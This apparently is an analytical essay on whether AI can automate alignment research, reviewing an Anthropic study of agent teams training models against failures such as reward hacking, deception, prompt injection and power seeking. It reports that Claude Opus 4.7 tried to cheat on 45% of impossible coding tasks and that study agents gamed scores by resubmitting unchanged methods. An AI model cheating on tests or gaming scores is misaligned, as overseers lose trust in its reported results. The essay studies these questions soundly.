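Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they don't measure how often it does. They cite Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that had no honest solution, but this is weak evidence of how often subtle errors would get past a reviewer. Nobody has shown that human-written safety assessments would be more reliable, either. Bowkis and colleagues propose having agents redo finished research projects whose results they haven't seen, which would begin to provide an answer.

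Cirstea suggested in a comment that current AI systems, which he considers safe, could help prepare for work that is harder to evaluate. They could study how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, take over some of the reviewing, or do the laborious image analysis needed for whole brain emulation, the proposed simulation of a human brain on a computer. Carlsmith similarly wants automated empirical research to improve the methods for judging conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because success on tasks people can check may not carry over to tasks they can't, and it is hard to tell whether it has.

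### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

The best test so far of the checkable kind of research came from Anthropic in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, one at a time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. If a monitor approved the code, the agent spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the agents could see each other's results. They continued for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped.

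For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these improvements over three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. The table gives the best result that Chen and colleagues report for each problem.

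| Problem | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets demographic groups shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Misuses personal information | 57% |
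| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds confident when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But training also made the models worse at following detailed instructions for all ten problems, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them, and the study's safeguard could reliably detect only larger drops.

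Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But cheap trial and error is the advantage Cirstea predicted. At $4 an hour per agent, model fees for a full 48-hour run are about $960, less than eight hours' pay for one researcher at $150 an hour, though GPU costs are extra.

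Cirstea has also argued that models from about a year earlier already had research taste roughly as good as a PhD student's at a top institution. The study gives this some support, because the agents did no better when they started from human ideas. But the agents mostly followed the dominant literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy were variations on one published approach.

In a smaller test closer to Cirstea's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 designed alignment training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that produced the score.

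A second check found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The study is good evidence for the middle part of Cirstea's argument, that AI can do a lot of useful alignment work cheaply. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the study doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues, because it used problems for which people had already built a way to measure success.

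### Ten times faster, and then a pause

In later comments, Cirstea was "pretty confident" that AI could speed up prosaic safety research (work on current kinds of AI system) at least tenfold without adding more than 1% a year to existential risk. He thought 1% was probably a conservative upper bound.

The tenfold figure is demanding if it means finishing projects in a tenth of the time. If AI takes over a share $f$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

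$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Even if AI did 80% of the work instantly, the work would finish only five times faster, and a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do at least 90% of it. In the Anthropic study, people still chose the problems and validated the benchmarks. Producing ten times as much output would be easier, since agents can run many projects at once.

To support his risk figure, Cirstea argued that AI posed little existential risk even though it could already win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and complete about half of software tasks that take a person four hours. He considered these skills among the most useful for safety research. He also thought developers had barely tried some simple precautions, such as removing the most dangerous material from training data.

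But models have since moved well past that level, so their earlier safety record is weaker evidence about the systems that would now do the research. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites recent incidents, one of them during the institute's own tests, in which AI agents did not behave as intended. None was an existential catastrophe, but a few years without one can't establish that the annual risk is as low as 1%. Even if the risk were 20% a year, there would be about an even chance of getting through three years without a catastrophe. A 1% annual risk is also a lot to accept for long, since it adds up to nearly 10% over a decade.

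By the same reasoning, he doubted that it was the right time to pause AI development, even if a pause were politically possible, which he thought it obviously wasn't. He thought it would be better to pause after automating safety research or speeding it up about tenfold, because the pause would then give a huge automated workforce time to work, rather than just a small number of people.

This depends on safety research speeding up early enough. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because they have clearer measures of success and rely more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast came from about a week's thought and a model with high uncertainty. But if it is right, waiting for safety research to speed up would mean waiting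 through the period when AI is advancing fastest.

Cirstea strongly disagrees that capabilities are ahead. He says published results are already stronger for automated safety research, and cites agents that found better ways to attack language models to test them, and others working on how weak supervisors can train stronger models. He thinks part of the reason is that safety experiments often need much less computing power, so agents can make more attempts on the same budget. The 30-minute training runs in the Anthropic study fit this explanation well.

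But published results are a poor guide to who is ahead, because companies have good reasons to share safety findings and keep their methods for building stronger models secret. Cirstea himself has shared a quotation from a video, according to which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" another of the company's models. That sounds like a substantial piece of automated AI development. Chen and colleagues also warn that safety progress may slow as the remaining failures begin to take days of agent activity to observe, while feedback on capabilities stays easier to get.

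### Public opinion and politics

Cirstea doesn't expect public pressure to do much for AI safety. He cites a study of 2,147 people in the United States and China in which the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be around 30% for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority. He concluded that support for AI safety in polls would take a long time to become policy, and that much of the policy would be ineffective or misguided. The same study found that people want society to spend far more on preventing extinction, so it also gives politicians some reason to act.

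He was harsher about a British campaign for citizens' assemblies on AI with binding powers, which he thought "would probably be a disaster" given how misinformed much of the public had been about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. This is a better argument against a referendum, because members of a citizens' assembly normally hear from experts and deliberate before deciding, so their earlier beliefs matter less.

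His distrust extends to the US government. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Cirstea asked when the community would discuss whether helping the current administration get advanced AI, especially exclusive access to it, might be very harmful. In what he called a "lukewarm take", he suggested that EU citizens might now do more good by pushing for Europe's own advanced AI than by working on safety for American companies. That is in tension with his 2023 proposal, in which he hoped for more coordination and less racing, since Europe would be another competitor.
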